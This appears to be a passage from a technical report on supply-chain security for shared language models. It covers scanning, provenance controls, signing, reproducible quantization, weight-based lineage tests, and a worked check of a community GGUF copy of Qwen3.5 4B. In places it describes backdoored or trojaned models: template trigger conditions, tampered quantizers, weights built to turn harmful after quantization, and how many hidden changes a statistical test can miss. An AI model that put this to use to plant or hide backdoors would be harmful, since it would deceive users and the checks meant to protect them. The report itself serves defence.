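Scanning models by running them can produce far fewer false alarms. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a scan of 40,162 PyTorch and Keras repositories in which every flagged case turned out to be malicious. With no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about 0.0075%, or at most 245 false alarms across Hugging Face if the result held for all its models.

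ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day, so checking the whole hub would take nearly two years on one machine or about a week on a hundred. A hub could instead use ModelShield only on models that a faster scanner has flagged. One machine could process the 565 alarms from the 10,000-model check in less than three hours. This would remove many of the false alarms, but in that check it would also have cleared three of the eight malicious models.

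False alarms help explain why a hub might prefer warnings to automatic blocking. JFrog found that another scanner had marked a legitimate model with three million monthly downloads as suspicious, and blocking it would have disrupted many users. But people learn to ignore warnings. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with the "suspicious" label in March 2025 and argues that users had stopped taking the label seriously.

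False alarms are more manageable for chat templates, because many models share the same one. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. If a hub scanned each distinct template once, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms. Even a rate of 5% would produce only about 157, which one person could read in a week at fifteen minutes each. Scanning only distinct files doesn't help much with altered weights, since almost every fine-tune is different, and someone still has to find the trigger behind each alarm from the adapter detectors described earlier.

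## Which provenance controls are realistic

Provenance controls are only meant to establish who published a file, what they made it from and whether it has changed since, whereas a scanner has to recognise something harmful in it. The easiest controls take a user a few minutes, while the hardest depend on publishers who have had little reason to cooperate.

### Pinning a version and checking hashes

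A repository can change after someone has tested it. Hugging Face's download tool fetches the latest version by default, according to the company's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, but a user can pin a model by requesting a particular commit. Pinning the first version of the two trojan models from November 2026 would have kept out the malicious templates added later, but not the trojan itself.

Comparing checksums shows whether the files on disk match those on the hub. Hugging Face offers a command that does this and reports missing or extra files. The check catches damaged downloads and files altered on the user's machine, but not malicious uploads, because the hub's checksums are computed from whatever the uploader supplied.

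A single hash for a whole GGUF file is often too coarse, because fixing a typo in the template changes it just as replacing the weights would. The hashing tool in llama.cpp therefore also hashes each tensor, so a user can check the weights even if the metadata has changed. The tool can compare its hashes with a saved list, as Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) describes. Matching tensor hashes don't show that the tokenizer or template is unchanged, because both are stored in the metadata.

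Users can do all of this without the publisher's help. Hashing a file that fits on a laptop takes little time, though *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to check models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their use. There seem to be no figures on how many people pin versions or check hashes. People who write merge recipes could also help by naming a commit for each source model.

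### Comparing the small files with the originals

The tokenizer, chat template and configuration files are small, and the developer's repository usually contains the originals. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the developer's version. They suggest running this check automatically before a model goes into production. An added condition that looks for a trigger phrase would show up as extra lines, even if it were partly disguised.

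Users can compare tokenizers in the same way, entry by entry. Divyanshu notes that people rarely verify tokenizers and recommends integrity checks before deployment. An honest uploader has few reasons to change the text of an existing token, so a changed entry is a strong warning.

Missing settings are more often accidental. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, examined 305 files in Ollama's official library and found that 26 lacked a setting that controls how the runtime splits text before tokenizing it. Twelve of the 26 were copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, in which 6% to 8% of prompt tokens were wrong. Those copies did badly on programming tasks, although Patodiya does not settle on a cause. The other fourteen files worked.

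Templates are the hardest of these files to compare strictly, because people have good reasons to edit them. Organisations add system prompts, change the turn markers or insert safety rules like those in the defensive template that Fogel and colleagues tested. Uploaders also adapt templates to particular runtimes. A check that flags every difference would flag all of these edits, which is why Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical at the scale of a hub.

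The noise is much less of a problem for a company adopting one model, since somebody can read the few lines that differ. Most runtimes also let the company load the developer's template instead of the bundled one, so that nobody has to judge the edit. This would discard any repair the uploader made, so the company should test the model again afterwards. A hub could help by displaying the differences on the model's page, but none appears to do so.

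### Signing

To sign a model, the publisher's software first writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of every file in the repository with its hash. The publisher then signs the manifest. Verification then fails if the weights, tokenizer or template change, so one signature covers the whole package.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties a model's signature to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the person verifying the model specifies which identity should have signed it and which service authenticates that identity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for such signatures, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation with industry partners.

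Large companies have made the most progress. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the foundation and Google built the signing format into Kaggle, Google's hub. The software is still young, and its October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), carried an "alpha" label. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out roles for model producers and users, and maturity levels for adopting signing in stages.

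Signing is much rarer among people who make secondary artifacts. Hugging Face marks commits as verified if the author signed them with a personal key, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure. As of 2026, Fogel and colleagues still describe GGUF files as circulating without signatures or any record of who has handled them.

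Hugging Face added a related control, trusted publishing, on 8 June 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). A publisher who automates uploads no longer has to store an access token that works until somebody revokes it. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains that the build system instead proves its identity and receives a token that lasts one hour and works for one repository. This makes it harder for a thief to upload files under a respected publisher's name, but it doesn't restrict what the publisher uploads.

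A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the file is safe, which is the main limit of signing. Whoever uploaded the five malicious GGUF models could have signed them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about quantized copies: someone who secretly alters a model while quantizing it can sign the result just as validly as an honest volunteer can. The developer's signature on the original weights can't verify a quantized copy, because quantization changes nearly all of the bytes. Every fine-tune, merge and quantized copy needs a new signature from whoever made it.

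Supporters of signing can reply that identity and history still make abuse harder and riskier. An attacker can open a new account for free, but building a reputation takes time, and the attacker loses it once someone discovers the attack. Signing also speeds up removal, because moderators who find one malicious file can look for others signed by the same identity, including on other hubs.

This reply is convincing only if users distrust unsigned files, which is impractical while almost every community file is unsigned. But the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai studied came from only 61 publishers, so persuading those publishers to sign would cover many of the files people run.

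### Lineage records and bills of materials

Signatures identify a model's publisher but don't record which model the publisher started from. Hugging Face has a parent-model tag for this, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the tag is optional and that the hub doesn't verify it. The paper cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the hub document no parent.

Hugging Face has nevertheless made lineage more visible. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, added in May, that shows only base models and hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. The filter presumably relies on the same tags. If so, a fine-tune could appear among the base models if its uploader names no parent.

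A bill of materials is a fuller record that lists a product's components in a form software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have sections for AI models, where a publisher can list parent models, datasets and licences. Tools can write part of the record automatically, and *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites ALOHA, a tool for Hugging Face. But a tool that reads the model's page can record only what the uploader disclosed. According to Liu and Tsai, CycloneDX also doesn't require publishers to list the calibration data or build settings used to make a quantized copy.

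A lineage record is the uploader's claim and proves nothing by itself. It is most useful after a problem is discovered. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, a company with good records can quickly list which of its own models descend from it. For the same reason, records are worth keeping for models that a company modifies internally, where nobody has a motive to lie.

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty to document a modified model, but it applies to few of the people discussed here. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the Act, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter, merging models or quantizing one normally takes far less, so hobbyists and most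 companies fall below the threshold.

### Build records

In SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, the build system rather than the uploader signs a statement of what it produced, from which inputs and by which process. For a quantized model, the statement could name the commit of the original weights, the version of the quantizer and the hash of the calibration file. A user who trusts the build system would then not have to trust the uploader's description, but the statement can't show that the inputs were harmless.

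Liu and Tsai checked how much of this information publishers already provide. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, dropped two that contained no model weights, and examined one file's header and the model card in each of the other 198. None recorded the compiler, type of processor or arithmetic settings used to build the quantizer. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, and eighteen of those came from two publishers who use standard wording.

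The GGUF format has no standard field for these details, so llama.cpp's developers would need to add one. SLSA records already have room for them, but Liu and Tsai argue that someone must define which entries a quantized model requires. This seems achievable, because the information is short and most of it is available to the software when it runs.

### Rebuilding a copy from its recipe

A user who repeats the quantization and gets an identical file doesn't have to trust anyone's account of how the file was made. This kind of check can work on a large scale, at least for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian Linux rebuild to exactly the same bytes.

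Liu and Tsai tried it with five models from one publisher, who shares the full-precision weights and importance matrix for each. The table shows how many tensors in the 4-bit files matched on an ordinary x86 processor, first with the details on the model card and then with the mixture of number formats the publisher had actually used.

| Model | Tensors in file | Matched using the card | Matched using the actual mixture |
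|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 339 | 170 | 170 |

The cards listed the format as Q4_K_M, which normally means a standard mixture of tensor formats, but the publisher had kept some tensors of the first four models at higher precision. The GGUF header lists the format of every tensor, so a careful user can recover the mixture. The Qwen2.5 file used the standard mixture, but it came from an older version of llama.cpp whose results depend more on the machine, and Liu and Tsai could not reproduce it with any of the six setups they tried.

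The processor mattered for newer versions too. When a program computes a × b + c, some builds round once at the end and others also round after the multiplication. The difference is tiny, but it can change which grid the quantizer uses for a group of weights. With one compiler setting, newer versions produced the same 4-bit files on both types of processor. The setting raised perplexity by 0.06%, which is within measurement error, but llama.cpp's developers had not made it the default by September 2026.

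The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and text, and every entry differed, typically by about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to share the matrix itself, along with its hash.

A provenance check that accepts near matches isn't enough to rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai built a statistical test to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between machines, and estimated that an attacker could still hide about two million small random changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test also missed a few targeted changes they made, which led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

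An exact match shows that the quantizer worked as specified on the stated inputs. The check would expose a tampered quantizer like the one in LLMQuA, or weights swapped before compression. It would not expose full-precision weights prepared to become harmful after quantization, because an untampered quantizer would also produce the harmful copy. A user can avoid much of this risk by starting from the original developer's weights. In the one case Liu and Tsai tested, converting the developer's files reproduced the publisher's full-precision GGUF exactly.

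A faithful copy can also perform badly. Patodiya rebuilt five files from Ollama's library that had solved none of 164 programming tasks, and all five matched the rebuilt versions tensor for tensor. Four were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B made without an importance matrix. With the matrix added, three of the four solved between 76 and 113 tasks.

In Liu and Tsai's sample, 148 of 198 repositories had both the source weights and any calibration data publicly available. Outsiders could rebuild at most that many, because none of the repositories included the build settings. GPTQ and AWQ files may be even harder to reproduce, because graphics processors can introduce further variation. Liu and Tsai suggest that such files may need special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

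Merges should be easier to rebuild because they need no calibration texts. The recipe would still have to list the exact versions of the source models and the merging software, plus the random seed for methods that use randomness, such as DARE. No study seems to have counted how many published merges are reproducible.

### Testing which model another derives from

Even when the uploader gives no recipe or a false one, a model's weights contain evidence of its ancestry. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay far closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model.

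Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares matching samples of two models' weights and scores their similarity, where 1 means that the samples point in the same direction. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed to read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. Using this score and other signals, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its main test, with no false matches in 107 comparisons.

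The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. If x₀ is a sample of the base model's weights, x₁ to xₙ are samples from the source models and y is the sample from the merge, then

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₙ(xₙ − x₀)

The differences on the right are samples of the task vectors described earlier. They usually point in quite different directions, so only one set of proportions fits well. For a merge called Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Checking a model card this way takes less work than rebuilding the merge, but the user has to supply a list of possible source models, and the results are misleading if the real ones are missing.

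Other tests give a formal measure of confidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units within a layer can appear in any order without affecting the model's output. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, which a separately trained model would match only by chance. The test found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including pairs in which one model had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens.

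Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that withstands shuffling but no longer gives exact probabilities. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) report a score that did not change under disguises of this kind in their experiments. Heavy modification can also hide a model's origin unintentionally. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that one common similarity measure failed almost completely after pruning, which removes parts of a network.

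Tests that need only a model's answers are less accurate but work when the weights are unavailable. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same random prompts, counted how often both models chose the same next token, and compared the result with the agreement between unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true matches. The method assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for traces of the order of the original model's training data, which requires a record of that order.

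None of these tests shows that a model is safe, because a tampered copy of Qwen still derives from Qwen. Similarity scores can't reliably separate tampered copies from untampered ones either. Bin Adil and Aamir found an ordinary fine-tune that scored 0.9998 against its parent, higher than a 4-bit copy of Mistral with no other changes scored against the original. At 4 bits and below, their tool can't tell a compressed original from a compressed light fine-tune. Weight tests also don't detect distillation.

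Derivation tests are therefore better suited to licence disputes and to tracing the descendants of a faulty model. Anyone can run Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, which had 37 base models in its database in July 2026, but no hub appears to run such a test on every upload.

### A company that wants a community-made copy

Suppose a company wants to run an internal assistant on a community-made 4-bit GGUF copy of Qwen3.5 4B, one of the models Liu and Tsai rebuilt. The uploader has also published the full-precision weights and the importance matrix. The table lists what the company can do about each part. Several parts are inside the GGUF file, but software can extract them.

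| Part | Check against Alibaba's original | Rebuild | Left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | Compare after conversion to GGUF | Convert Alibaba's files | Faults in Alibaba's own model |
| Quantized weights | Only a rough similarity score | Yes, tensor by tensor | Refusals lost to rounding |
| Importance matrix | No original exists | Not exactly, so keep the uploader's file and its hash | Effect on refusals |
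| Tokenizer | Yes, entry by entry | Convert Alibaba's files | Errors in the conversion |
| Chat template | Yes, but expect honest edits | Replace with Alibaba's | Refusals with the template in use |
| Sampling defaults | Yes | Set them explicitly | Refusals at those settings |
| Model card and parent tag | Compare with the other results | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Any adapter added later | No original exists | Rarely, without the training data | Lost refusals and backdoors |

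The company would first pin a commit and save the hashes, so that everyone tests and runs the same files. It would then compare the tokenizer, template and settings with Alibaba's. If nobody can explain why the template differs, using Alibaba's version is quicker than investigating.

Next, it would convert Alibaba's weights and quantize them with the uploader's importance matrix and the mixture of formats listed in the file's header. If all 441 tensors match, the uploader didn't alter the weights after the conversion or tamper with the rounding. A mismatch would not prove tampering, as the failure with Qwen2.5 7B shows.

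After rebuilding the file, the company no longer needs the uploader's copy, because it has made its own. For a model of this size, a company with the skills to do this may as well quantize Alibaba's weights itself. Rebuilding makes more sense as a service to others. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a public log where nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Ordinary users could then look up a file instead of rebuilding it themselves.

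The company still has to test the assistant as its employees will use it, with the final file, runtime, template, system prompt and sampling settings. It should first run a quick check for a broken copy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recommends either a test of 100 common words or a single perplexity measurement, and Patodiya's test of 15 programming tasks takes about 30 seconds. Neither measures safety, so the company should also send several hundred harmful and harmless requests to both the assistant and the full-precision original, then compare how often each refuses. If it later adds an adapter, it should repeat the comparison.

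Provenance checks help most against backdoors, which testing is least reliable at catching. If the tensors match a rebuild from Alibaba's weights and the template and tokenizer are Alibaba's own, the uploader has almost nowhere left to hide a backdoor. These comparisons would not detect a backdoor in Alibaba's original release.
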